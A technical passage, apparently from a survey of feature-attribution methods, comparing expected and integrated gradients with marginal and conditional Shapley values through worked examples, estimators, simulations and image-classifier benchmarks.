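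For the loan case, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans and ranked each applicant's features, once by marginal and once by conditional Shapley values. They then set up to ten features to their averages in order of rank. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This follows almost from the definitions, because the log odds in a logistic regression are linear, so a feature's marginal Shapley value equals the drop in log odds when that feature alone is set to its average. The test also relies on the assumption that an applicant can change one feature and keep the others fixed. Someone who takes a better-paid job may also change her address, length of employment and debts, and neither Shapley value predicts the combined effect.

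For the biological case, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. Marginal values worked about as well when they instead trained an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. This took seconds, while computing the conditional values took six hours.

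Being true to the data does not mean finding causes. Frye and colleagues show that for a model that predicts the label probabilities perfectly, the worth of a group in the conditional game is $p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the label given those features alone. Conditional values then measure how informative the features are about the label. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which this misleads. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, and the reading is

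$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise},$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten in grams and $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, so $C$ alone says nothing about $Y$. Once the glucose reading is known, however, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because it offers another explanation for a high reading. The conditional Shapley value therefore counts a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, and a careless reader might conclude that it protects against the disease. Statisticians call this collider bias: two independent causes become associated once we condition on their common effect. Martin and Haufe avoid it by treating the other features as set instead of observed, which gives breakfast an attribution of zero, but their method requires knowledge of the causal structure.

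Gnasso (2026) calls the disagreement unsettled in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, and treats the marginal and conditional values as different quantities rather than as a good and a bad estimate of the same one. That seems right, and it means that expected gradients can't be faulted for missing the conditional value if the question was about the model.

### Unrealistic points on the straight line

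Expected gradients avoids hybrid points, but its straight lines can still stray from the data, by an amount that depends on the shape of the distribution. Take two standard normal features correlated at 0.8, with input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(-1, -1)$. The hybrid point $(1, -1)$ has about one eighty-fifth of the probability density of either endpoint, while the midpoint of the line, $(0, 0)$, is where the density is highest. Sundararajan and Najmi similarly observe that, for images, the line from a black baseline passes through darker versions of the same picture, whereas a hybrid is a patchwork of black and original pixels.

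With baselines drawn from real images, the line instead passes through blends of two images. In the outlier data described above, with a noise level of 0.05, the midpoint between a typical example near 0 and one near 1 has every feature near 0.5. This is ten standard deviations from both groups, so no training example looks like it.

Keeping every line on the data does not make expected gradients an estimate of the conditional Shapley value, because a partial derivative also depends on the model's output at nearby points where only one feature has changed, and those points can lie outside the data. In the example of $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$, every point on every line has $x_1 = x_2$, as in the data, and the two models agree at all of them. Their gradients still differ, because changing one feature alone makes $x_1$ and $x_2$ unequal, which never happens in the data.

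### Estimating the conditional value

Computing conditional Shapley values requires estimating a conditional expectation for every group of features. The obvious estimate averages the predictions for training examples that match the input exactly on those features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if each of the input's values is unique in the data, conditioning on any one feature leaves only the input itself. In each ordering, the first feature then receives the entire difference between the input's prediction and the average prediction, so averaging over orderings gives all features equal shares, whatever the model. Accepting near matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how near a match has to be.

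More practical estimators follow one of two strategies. Monte Carlo methods draw the absent features from a model of their distribution given the present ones, such as a multivariate normal or a neural network. Regression methods use the fact that a conditional expectation minimises squared error:

$$v(S) = \arg\min_c\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - c)^2 \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Any regression that predicts the model's output from the features in $S$ therefore estimates the worth of $S$. An analyst can fit a separate regression for each group or train one network that accepts inputs with features masked out. Frye and colleagues compared a masked regression network with a generative network on four datasets. The regression network was more accurate on all four and needed about a tenth as many evaluations of the model, but it has to be retrained for each model being explained. Yeh and colleagues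 prove that a flexible enough regression network, trained to the minimum of its loss on a finite dataset, reproduces the exact-match estimate, including its faults. Strong regularisation can prevent this, so the quality of the estimate depends on how the analyst regularises the network.

In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) reduce the computation needed for separate regressions by using TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a dataset as context and makes predictions without retraining, so it can handle each group of features in turn. They scored the methods by the squared difference between the model's prediction and the estimated worth of each group. Even a perfect method would score above zero, because the features in a group rarely determine the prediction.

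On a dataset of abalone measurements whose continuous features had an average correlation of 0.89, the best TabPFN version scored 1.14 and the previous best method 1.18. The marginal game, which fills in absent features without regard to the present ones, scored 9.14. On census data with an average correlation of only 0.06, TabPFN scored 0.029 and the marginal game 0.041. Marginal values can thus approximate conditional values very poorly when features are strongly related. TabPFN did best on smooth models, while tree-based regressions were slightly better for explaining tree-based models.

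The choice of software often determines which kind of Shapley value a user gets. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) points out that the shap package mainly estimates marginal values, while the R and Python package described in *shapr* (2025) estimates conditional ones.

Most of these tools return a number without a margin of error. Gnasso derives confidence intervals for a feature's conditional importance over a whole dataset. This importance is how much knowing the feature reduces the squared error in predicting the model's output. In 100 simulated datasets of 500 rows, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature. The simulations used normally distributed features and a method that assumes a normal form of dependence. If the assumed form is wrong, the intervals centre on the importance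 under the assumed distribution, and more data will not correct them.

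## Where neural networks break the condition, and by how much

A trained neural network is almost never a multilinear function plus an additive one. Its activation functions, pooling layers and output layer can each break this form. Treating a patch of pixels, or all the numbers that encode a word, as a single feature can make expected gradients differ from Shapley values even when the model meets the condition.

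### Kinks

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network's prediction is piecewise linear, which means the input space splits into regions and the prediction is a linear function of the features within each region.

A ReLU network is linear within each region, so the effect of one feature there does not depend on any other, and every mixed derivative is zero. The mixed derivatives of a multilinear plus additive function are polynomials, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. A ReLU network can therefore be multilinear plus additive only if it has no interactions, which makes it additive. It can approximate the product $x_1 x_2$ as closely as we like, but it can't equal it.

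Sun and Sundararajan proved that if the two methods agree on a smooth function at every pair of points, the function must be in the class. The same holds for networks with kinks. Averaging a network's predictions over small random shifts of the input gives a smooth function whose attributions are averages of the network's own attributions at shifted pairs of points. If the two methods agreed on the network at every pair, they would also agree on the smoothed version. The smoothed version would then be in the class however small the shifts, and so would the network.

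The interactions of a ReLU network all lie on its kinks, where the slopes jump. With two features and a single baseline, the gap between integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value is half the difference between the interaction above the diagonal of the box and the interaction below it, so it depends on where the kinks cross the box. One example is the unit $f = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - c)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(5, 1)$. For $c = 3$, the diagonal cuts the kink in half, and both methods give $(2.5, 0.5)$. For $c = 2$, two-thirds of the kink lies above the diagonal, and integrated gradients gives $(3.33, 0.67)$ while the baseline Shapley value is $(3.5, 0.5)$.

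Gaps are larger when the weights have opposite signs. For $f = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(5, 4)$, the prediction rises from 0 to 1. The unit is active along the whole line from baseline to input, so integrated gradients gives $(5, -4)$. At the hybrid points $(5, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$ the outputs are 5 and 0, so the Shapley values are $(3, -2)$. The two methods differ by 2 on each feature, which is twice the change in the prediction.

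Smooth activations such as tanh have no kinks, but they are still nonlinear in a sum of features, as the cube $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ was. In transformers, attention is another source of nonlinearity because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the same inputs.

### Minimum and maximum

Max-pooling layers in image networks output the largest of several values, and pairs of ReLUs can also compute a maximum or minimum. The standard example is $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(5, 1)$. The second feature is always smaller on the line between them, so the gradient is $(0, 1)$ and integrated gradients gives $(0, 1)$. The minimum is 0 at both hybrid points, $(5, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Whichever feature switches from its baseline value to its input value second therefore raises the minimum to 1, so the baseline Shapley value is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$.

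The February 2020 preprint by Sundararajan and Najmi gives the Shapley attributions for this example as 2.5 and −1.5. These correctly add up to 1, but they don't follow from the paper's own definition, in which an absent feature takes its baseline value of 0. They follow instead from dropping absent features from the comparison, so that the minimum is 5 with only the first feature present and 1 with only the second. Sundararajan and Najmi interpret the signs as the first feature pushing the minimum up and the second pushing it down, but neither of the correct values is negative. Both features have to rise for the minimum to rise, so the Shapley value credits them equally, while integrated gradients credits only the smaller one.

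Integrated gradients is also unstable here. Moving the input from $(1.01, 1)$ to $(1, 1.01)$ switches all the credit from the second feature to the first, while the Shapley values stay at one half each. The jump occurs because the baseline $(0, 0)$ lies on the kink, where $x_1 = x_2$. A baseline of zeros can easily lie on a kink, but a baseline drawn from continuous data almost never will, so averaging over a background distribution removes these jumps.

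Averaging over baselines does not remove the gap. If we add a second, equally likely baseline at $(4, 0)$, both methods give $(0, 1)$ for that baseline, because the box from there to $(5, 1)$ contains none of the kink. Averaged over the two baselines, expected gradients gives $(0, 1)$ and the marginal Shapley value is $(\tfrac14, \tfrac34)$.

Feng and colleagues study the maximum for inputs between −1 and 1, but their formula for integrated gradients contains an error. They give the first feature $x_1$ if $x_1 + x_2 > 0$, and 0 otherwise. At $(0.2, 0.5)$ this would attribute 0.2 to the first feature and, by symmetry, 0.5 to the second, although the maximum has risen by only 0.5. From a baseline of zeros, the condition should be $x_1 > x_2$, because the larger feature determines the maximum along the whole line. They omit the Shapley formula, which is

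$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[\max(x_1, 0) + \max(x_1, x_2) - \max(x_2, 0)\bigr].$$

At $(0.2, 0.5)$, integrated gradients gives $(0, 0.5)$ and the Shapley value is $(0.1, 0.4)$. In general, if both features have moved in the same direction from the baseline, the two methods differ on each feature by half the smaller change. If the features have moved in opposite directions, the methods agree.

### The scale of the output

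Whether the two methods agree can depend on which version of the output the analyst explains. The product of two positive features is multilinear, and its logarithm is additive, since $\ln(x_1 x_2) = \ln x_1 + \ln x_2$. The methods agree on both. Suppose instead that the shop wants the probability of taking at least £1,000 in a day, and models it as $\sigma(x_1 x_2 - 10)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ is the sigmoid function. This function is not multilinear, additive, or a sum of the two. For the weekday baseline $(2, 3)$ and the explained day $(4, 5)$, the attributions to customers and spend are as follows.

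| Output | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Takings, $x_1 x_2$ | 8, 6 | 8, 6 |
| Logarithm of takings | 0.69, 0.51 | 0.69, 0.51 |
| Probability of reaching the target | 0.57, 0.41 | 0.68, 0.30 |

The same thing happens with logistic regression, although the methods agree exactly on the log odds because these are linear. Suppose the baseline applicant's log odds of loan approval are −4, and the explained applicant's income adds 6 and her low debt adds 2. The probability of approval then rises by 0.96. Integrated gradients divides this rise in the ratio 6 to 2, giving 0.72 to income and 0.24 to low debt, because the slope of the sigmoid multiplies both partial derivatives equally. The Shapley values are 0.86 for income and 0.10 for low debt, because income alone raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.88, while low debt alone raises it only to 0.12.

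Explaining the log odds instead of the probability removes this part of the gap, but for a ReLU network the part caused by kinks remains. The switch also changes what the attributions measure. A feature that moves the log odds from 6 to 10 has a large attribution in log odds but almost none in probability.

### Words, patches and other groups

A language model receives each word, or piece of a word, as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. To get one attribution per word, analysts usually add up the attributions of the vector's entries. Image explanations often do the same with patches of pixels, and even a single pixel's attribution can be a sum over its three colour channels.

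By the chain rule, adding up integrated gradients within each group gives the integrated gradients of a coarser model that has one variable per group, namely the group's position between baseline and input. That coarser model can be outside the class even when the original is inside it. Take $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$, with a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones, and put the first two features in one group. If $s_1$ is the position of the group and $s_2$ the position of the third feature, the coarser model is

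$$f = s_1^2 s_2.$$

Integrated gradients gives each feature $\tfrac13$, so the group of two receives $\tfrac23$ and the third feature receives $\tfrac13$. With the groups as players, each has a Shapley value of $\tfrac12$, because the product is zero until both groups are switched on. Expected gradients with this single baseline differs from the Shapley values by the same amount. The two methods would agree if every interaction were a plain product of features that either all came from one group or included at most one from each group.

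Adding up individual Shapley values also gives $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac13$, so these sums aren't the Shapley values over groups either. The Owen value from game theory first divides the total among the groups and then divides each group's share among its members. Here it gives $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac12$. Sundararajan and Najmi show that Deep SHAP, which applies Shapley values layer by layer, gives the same numbers if the network computes $x_1 x_2$ first and then multiplies by $x_3$. If the network computes $x_2 x_3$ first, the $\tfrac12$ goes to $x_1$, although the function is the same.

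An example from Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, separates the three ways of scoring a group. A credit model estimates the probability of default as

$$\sigma(-10 + x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3),$$

where $x_1$ counts payments less than three months late, $x_2$ counts payments more than three months late, and $x_3$ is another feature of the applicant. The explained input is $(0, 40, 20)$ and the baseline is all zeros. A bank could record the same payment history as the total number of late payments and the number that are more than three months late, which makes the input $(40, 40, 20)$ and changes no prediction. The attributions to payment history and to the other feature are:

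| | First coding | Second coding |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, summed | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| Baseline Shapley values, summed | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Shapley value over groups | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Any one nonzero feature alone raises the probability of default to nearly 1. The second coding has three nonzero features instead of two, so the summed Shapley values change. Anyone comparing expected gradients with the Shapley value of a word or an image patch needs to specify which of the last two rows they mean.

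### Simulations with a known function

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes expected gradients as a method developed to approximate Shapley values efficiently. There are few direct measurements of how close the approximation is on trained networks. Most of the evidence concerns integrated gradients with a single baseline.

Feng and colleagues ran two simulations in which they knew the true function. The first was additive:

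$$f(x) = \max(0, x_1) + x_2^3 + e^{-2x_3} + \frac{1}{1 + |x_4|} + \sqrt{|x_5|}.$$

Feng and colleagues drew 10,000 examples with independent features uniform between −1 and 2, added noise with variance 0.25, and fitted ReLU networks that they tuned by cross-validation. They then explained 100 random inputs relative to the midpoint, where every feature is 0.5. The two methods agree exactly on the true function, so any gap comes from the fitted network. The gaps were similar in size for the first three features, smaller for the fifth and much smaller for the fourth, whose term varies by only 0.67 over the range. They judged the gaps "not substantial".

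A network can predict well and still have such gaps, because small errors in the predictions can hide large errors in the gradients. Suppose a network has learned the shop's takings almost perfectly, as

$$f = x_1 x_2 + 0.01\sin\bigl(100(x_1 - x_2 + 1)\bigr).$$

The network's predictions are never wrong by more than 0.01, or £1. But for the weekday baseline, integrated gradients gives 10 and 4 instead of 8 and 6, because the line follows the ripple where its slope is steepest. The Shapley values change by less than 0.01. In general, if a network's predictions are within some error of the true function at the hybrid points, its Shapley values are within twice that error of the true ones, but integrated gradients has no such guarantee.

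The second simulation included interactions. Its true function was the sum of eight features plus four terms: the product $x_1 x_2$, half of $x_3 x_4^2$, twice the larger of $x_5$ and $x_6$, and 1.5 times the absolute value of $x_7 + x_8$.

Of the interactions, only the product $x_1 x_2$ belongs to the class, so the true function has no gap for the first two features but does for the others. Feng and colleagues present the gaps as histograms, but we can calculate the typical size for some terms. For $0.5\,x_3 x_4^2$, the gap averages 0.05 in absolute value over random inputs and never exceeds 0.28. For $2\max(x_5, x_6)$, it averages 0.25 and can reach 1.5. By comparison, the linear term in each of these features contributes 0.75 on average.

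When Feng and colleagues fitted a network to this function, gaps also appeared for $x_1$, and the gaps for the other features were not substantially larger than those of the true function. They conclude that the differences are "not excessively big" and that users can choose between the methods based on convenience. That seems fair for networks like these, with at most eight independent features and a fairly smooth target. Even here, the maximum calls for caution, because its average gap is a third of the linear term's average contribution.

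### Image classifiers

The gap is far larger in the one close comparison on images, in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026). The method puts the features in a random order, cuts the order into blocks, and switches on one block at a time. The features in a block move together along a straight line and are credited by integrated gradients. Averaged over orders, the attributions range from integrated gradients, with a single block, to the baseline Shapley value, with one feature per block. The method estimates the integrals by evaluating the gradient at one random position in each block. With a single block, this is the expected-gradients estimator for a background of one image.

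They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of greyscale images of clothing with 784 pixels each, and used an image of all zeros as the baseline. For 40 images, they estimated the baseline Shapley values from 10,000 random orders. A second, independent run came out almost identical, so the estimates had nearly converged. They then measured the distance of other attribution maps from this reference by the relative squared error,

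$$\frac{\lVert a - \phi \rVert^2}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2},$$

where $a$ is the map under test and $\phi$ the map of Shapley values. A perfect match scores 0, and a blank map, with zero for every pixel, scores 1.

The single-block version stayed above 1.1 however many draws they averaged. By this measure, the gaps $a - \phi$ were together larger than the Shapley values themselves, so integrated gradients was further from the Shapley values than a blank map. A difference in overall scale cannot explain this, because integrated gradients and the Shapley values add up to the same total. The cancellation seen in $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ may be part of the explanation. Schut and colleagues note that integrated gradients often gives strongly positive and strongly negative values to neighbouring pixels, even in nearly uniform parts of an image. If those values cancel within a patch, the error for whole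 patches could be much smaller than the error for pixels, but this experiment did not measure the error for patches.

With eight or more blocks, the error fell almost to zero. Eight blocks still move about 98 pixels each, so most of the gap comes from the state of the rest of the image rather than from moving many pixels at once. With eight blocks, most pixels are at their baseline or input values, as they are at the hybrid points that the Shapley value uses, whereas with one block every pixel is partway between the two at the same time.

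Computing a converged reference was impractical for larger networks. A single random order took about 12 minutes for a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs. Schut and colleagues instead compared the methods with a deletion test, which replaces pixels with baseline values, from highest to lowest attribution, and averages the probability of the predicted class over the process. Lower scores are better.

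| | Fashion MNIST | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.216 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| Eight blocks | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| Random order | 0.537 | 0.160 | 0.514 |

The differences show that the two kinds of map rank pixels differently on large networks too. But the deletion test favours Shapley values, because deleting pixels produces the kind of patchwork image they evaluate. This advantage can disappear when the test and the attributions use different baselines. On the ResNet-50, with attributions from a black baseline, the eight-block method scored 0.011 and integrated gradients 0.031 when deletion turned pixels black (lower is better). When deletion turned pixels white, the eight-block method scored 0.183 and integrated gradients 0.080.

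Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, prefer the single straight line of integrated gradients to the many paths of the marginal Shapley value. They expect the line to pass closer to real data in nearly all cases, and in their experiments with missing data, the many paths could give less consistent attributions. A large gap therefore shows that integrated gradients estimates a network's Shapley values poorly, but not that it explains the network badly.

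It is uncertain how far these figures carry over to expected gradients, which average over a background of real images. Gaps with opposite signs at different baselines cancel in the average, but the Shapley values can also shrink, so the relative error could rise or fall.

### Comparisons with exact values

Researchers can calculate Shapley values exactly or almost exactly for networks with few inputs. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) did this for small networks, using $2^8$ model evaluations to get exact values on a yeast dataset and $2^16$ samples to estimate them on the others. Some of the test networks were untrained and had random weights, on the grounds that the error depends only on the explanation method. That is not true in general for gradient methods, because their error also depends on the function the network computes, which training changes. A network that has learned a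 nearly additive function can have much smaller errors than the same architecture with random weights.

Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified SHAP* that Shapley estimators have been tested on toy-sized networks or other kinds of model, and that the results may not generalise to real-world networks. They calculate exact values for larger cases with certified bounds, and use them to test three estimators that evaluate the model on groups of features. Their main comparisons do not include expected gradients. Adding it would be simple and would give the missing direct measurement of how far it differs from exact Shapley values, as long as both methods used the same background rows and output scale.

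### Benchmarks that measure something else

Erion and colleagues supported expected gradients with 18 benchmarks from the SHAP software, and it is easy to mistake these for evidence of agreement with Shapley values. Each benchmark ranks the features of an example by attribution, masks them step by step, and measures the area under the resulting curve. The 18 come from combining three choices:

- whether the test keeps or removes the top-ranked features
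- whether it ranks features by positive, negative or absolute attribution
- whether it masks a feature with its mean, with a value resampled from the data, or with an imputed value

The "keep positive" test with mean masking, for example, first masks the features with the least positive attributions. The model's output should then rise, and a better ranking makes it rise sooner.

They used two synthetic datasets with 60 features each and labels that were a linear function of the features. In one, the features were independent. In the other, some groups of three features had correlations of 0.99. They trained on 900 examples, tested on 100, and drew 200 background examples per explanation, having found that the attributions stabilized after 100 to 200. They compared expected gradients with integrated gradients, plain gradients and random attributions.

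On the correlated data, expected gradients had the best score on 17 of the 18 benchmarks, though often by a small margin. On the "keep positive" test above, it scored 3.731 and integrated gradients scored 3.667. Erion and colleagues report a p-value of $7.2 \times 10^{-5}$, which is the probability of at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin. Because the benchmarks all score the same attributions of the same model, they are not independent, and the evidence is weaker than the p-value indicates.

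This design does not test whether expected gradients agrees with Shapley values. Shapley values were not among the methods compared, and the scores depend only on how the attributions rank the features. Cubing every attribution would leave all 18 scores unchanged but destroy any numerical match with Shapley values. The linear labels would also make such a test too easy, because a model that learns them well is close to linear, and expected gradients equals the marginal Shapley value on a linear model.

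Benchmarks based on annotated images have a similar limitation. Cedro and Chlebus score Gradient SHAP on 11 vision models by how well its heatmaps match regions people have marked, such as the infected area of a lung. If a classifier relies on something outside the marked region, such as a label in the corner of the X-ray, its exact Shapley values would score badly, and a method that missed the label could score better.

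## Why the difference can shrink when there are many small features

Expected gradients is most useful for models with hundreds or thousands of features, where exact Shapley values are usually impractical to compute. The two methods can give more similar results in such models, and Aumann and Shapley's work on games with infinitely many players explains why. However, having many features doesn't guarantee similar results. On images with 784 pixels, integrated gradients was further from the Shapley values than a blank map was.

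### Cutting features into small steps

Sundararajan and Najmi derive integrated gradients by cutting each feature's change into $m$ equal steps and treating each step as a separate player, a derivation that Sun and Sundararajan had sketched in 2011. The resulting random walks concentrate on the diagonal because, after half of all the steps, each feature has usually made about half of its own, just as the top half of a well-shuffled pack contains about half of the red cards. With two features, the standard deviation of a feature's progress at that point is 50% of its range when $m = 1$, 11% when $m = 10$ and 3.5% when $m = 100$.

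Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, prove that for any function with continuous partial derivatives, the Shapley values converge to integrated gradients as the number of steps for every feature grows, even if the features have different numbers of steps. A feature's share is the expected total of the changes its steps cause when all the steps are taken in a random order. Each change equals the length of the step times the partial derivative at a nearby point. By their probability bound, with 1,000 steps per feature, the chance that a given feature ever strays from the diagonal by a tenth of its range is below one in 100 million. The derivatives at these points are therefore close to those on the diagonal, and the sum of the changes approaches the integral that defines integrated gradients.

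Aumann and Shapley treated a continuum of players as a limit of finite games. *Functional relevance based on the continuous Shapley value* (2024) also describes this approach, and Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) define the resulting "asymptotic value" precisely in *OperatorSHAP*. We divide the continuum into finitely many pieces, treat each piece as one player, calculate the Shapley values, and then divide the pieces further. If the total for a group's pieces tends to the same limit however we refine them, that limit is the group's asymptotic value.

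For a model, rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, and let $\mu_i(S)$ be the fraction of feature $i$'s tiny players that belong to the group $S$. If $f$ has continuous partial derivatives, the asymptotic value exists and equals

$$\varphi(S) = \int_0^1 \sum_i \mu_i(S)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}(t, \dots, t)\,dt.$$

For the group that contains all of feature $i$'s players and no others, this is the feature's integrated gradient.

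### The cube in small parts

The function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(5, 1)$, shows how quickly the values converge. Suppose we split the first feature into $m$ parts of size $5/m$ and the second into $m$ parts of size $1/m$, and the function now cubes the sum of all $2m$ parts.

Consider one part of size $w$, and let $u$ and $v$ stand for the sizes of other parts. When we expand the cube of the sum, this part appears in three kinds of term. It receives all of $w^3$, half of each $3w^2u$ and $3wu^2$, and a third of each $6wuv$. Its Shapley value is therefore

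$$\phi = w^3 + \tfrac32\sum_{u}\,(w^2u + wu^2) + 2w\sum_{\text{pairs}} uv.$$

Let $R$ be the sum of all the parts and $Q$ the sum of their squares. The other parts then add up to $R - w$, their squares add up to $Q - w^2$, and twice the sum of their pairwise products is $(R - w)^2 - (Q - w^2)$. Substituting these gives

$$\phi = w\left[R^2 + \tfrac12(Q - wR)\right].$$

Integrated gradients divides the total, $R^3$, in proportion to size, so a part of size $w$ receives $wR^2$. Here $R = 6$ and $Q = 26/m$, so the Shapley values of the first feature's parts sum to $5(36 - 2/m) = 180 - 10/m$, and those of the second feature's parts sum to $36 + 10/m$.

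| Parts per feature | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 46 |
| 10 | 179 | 37 |
| 100 | 179.9 | 36.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 180 | 36 |

With ten times as many parts, the gap is ten times smaller. It shrinks at the same rate in Belahcen and Mussard's example, $x_1x_2^2$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$. The second feature's Shapley value is ½ with one step and $\tfrac23 - \tfrac{1}{6m}$ with $m$ steps. With 50 steps it is 0.663, but they report the limiting value, 0.667.

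The equal split that one player per feature produces is a bias only if integrated gradients is the right answer, although Belahcen and Mussard call it "a permanent, irreducible bias". Someone who wants to know the effect of switching a whole feature on or off still needs the game with one player per feature.

The calculation is more useful for a model that already has many small features. If a network has 200 inputs of these sizes, then 179.9 and 36.1 are sums of its ordinary Shapley values, with each feature treated as one player.

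### Why small effects help

The random hybrid point $Z(t)$ switches each feature on with probability $t$. For the cube, the sum of the features at this point has mean $tR$ and variance $t(1-t)Q$. Halfway along the line, the mean is 3 however many parts there are, but the standard deviation falls from 2.55 with one part per feature to 0.81 with ten and 0.25 with 100. So with 200 small features, nearly every hybrid point has about the same sum as the matching point on the diagonal, and the model has about the same slope at both points.

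Both corrections in the Shapley formula become small when there are many small features. The term $\tfrac12 Q$ comes from the spread of the hybrid points. The term $-\tfrac12 wR$ comes from the feature's own switch, which is a jump of size $w$ instead of a gradual change.

When every feature increases the sum, we can also bound the gap. As a fraction of the integrated-gradients attribution, it is

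$$\frac{w - Q/R}{2R}.$$

Since $Q/R$ is a weighted average of the sizes, the gap is at most half the largest feature's share of the sum. If no feature contributes more than 1% of the sum, the two methods agree to within 0.5% on every feature. The same reasoning applies to other smooth functions of a sum, provided the slope varies little over the spread of the hybrid points.

The bound fails when features have opposing effects. Suppose 505 features each raise the sum by 1 and 495 each lower it by 1, so that $R = 10$ and $Q = 1{,}000$. Integrated gradients gives each of the 505 features 100, while their Shapley values are 595. With only 100 features, of which 55 raise the sum and 45 lower it, $R$ is still 10 but the Shapley value is 145, so the gap is larger with more features. With 1,000 features, the sum at a halfway hybrid point averages 5 but has a standard deviation of 16, so most of these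 points have sums far from 5, the sum at the midpoint of the diagonal.

This cancellation is probably common in neural networks, because their units usually have both positive and negative weights. It can occur even if every weight is positive when the baselines are real examples, because some features rise and others fall between baseline and input.

### Many features with a gap that stays

High dimension does nothing for an interaction that involves only a few features. Take $x_1^2x_2$ and add a thousand features that enter additively:

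$$f(x) = x_1^2x_2 + \sum_{j=3}^{1002} g_j(x_j).$$

Each added feature gets the same attribution from both methods, so adding these features doesn't change the gaps for the first two. If the first two features equal 1 and the background is independent standard normal, the gaps are still ⅓ and −⅓.

An error score for the whole set of attributions can fall even when some of them don't get more accurate. If each added feature has an attribution of 1, the relative squared error falls from 0.22 to 0.0002, although neither of the first two attributions has improved.

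For the difference to shrink, each feature's effect has to be small within the interactions it takes part in, not just small relative to the whole prediction. Suppose a model adds up 500 terms of the form $x_1^2x_2$, each with its own pair of features, and we explain the input of all ones with a baseline of all zeros. Each feature contributes around a thousandth of the total, yet integrated gradients still splits every term into ⅔ and ⅓, while the Shapley value splits it in half. The whole model has very many hybrid points, but each term depends on only four corners.

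Stiller and colleagues provide a test on trained neural operators, which are networks that predict the later state of a physical system from its initial state on a grid. Each grid point is a feature, and the same network accepts coarse and fine grids, so refining the grid resembles the splitting in the limit argument. They compared integrated gradients with Shapley values estimated from 300,000 model evaluations. The table gives the median error for Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model of fluid flow, and for the shallow-water equations, which describe flow in two dimensions. The error is scaled so that a map of zeros scores 1.

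| Grid points | Burgers' equation | Shallow water |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.043 | 0.731 |
| 256 | 0.094 | 0.455 |
| 1,024 | 0.317 | 0.529 |

The error does not fall steadily as the grid gets finer, and for Burgers' equation it rises. Sampling error in the reference values may contribute, since it tends to be larger on finer grids. Some features may also keep a large effect even on a finer grid. In another experiment, the network had connections that passed the value at a grid point directly to the output at the same point, and refining the grid would not weaken these connections.

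Another measure, which does not depend on the reference values, tests how well the sum of the attributions over a random group of grid points predicts the change in the network's output when only that group is switched on. On this measure, integrated gradients improved with resolution, from an $R^2$ of 0.956 to 0.985 for Burgers' equation and from 0.421 to 0.980 for shallow water. However, Stiller and colleagues attribute integrated gradients' good results on most of their systems to nearly additive games, which would produce agreement on any grid.

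The limit argument also needs a smooth output. Stiller and colleagues replaced the prediction with a binary output that was 1 if the prediction was closer to its value for the explained input than to its value for the baseline. Integrated gradients was then zero at every grid point, but the Shapley values were not.

Belahcen and Mussard compared one step per pixel with ten steps per pixel on a classifier of handwritten digits. They took an image of a 1 and an image of a 7 that differed in 109 pixels, and copied pixels from the 7 into the 1 in order of attribution. The classifier gave at least a 50% probability of a 7 after five pixels in the one-step order and after four in the ten-step order. It took 14 pixels when they were ordered by how much they differed between the two images. The rankings from the two Shapley games were thus about equally effective for this pair of images, but the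 test does not measure how much the attributions differ.

### An integrated-gradients version of cohort Shapley

Hama and colleagues apply integrated gradients to a different function instead of relying on the network's shape. They argue that this function is nearly multilinear when there are many features. They start from cohort Shapley, a relative of the conditional Shapley value. In cohort Shapley, the worth of a group of features is the average outcome over the cohort, which is the set of examples similar to the explained one on those features. The outcomes can be stored predictions, measured values or the model's errors. The analyst must define what counts as similar for each feature.

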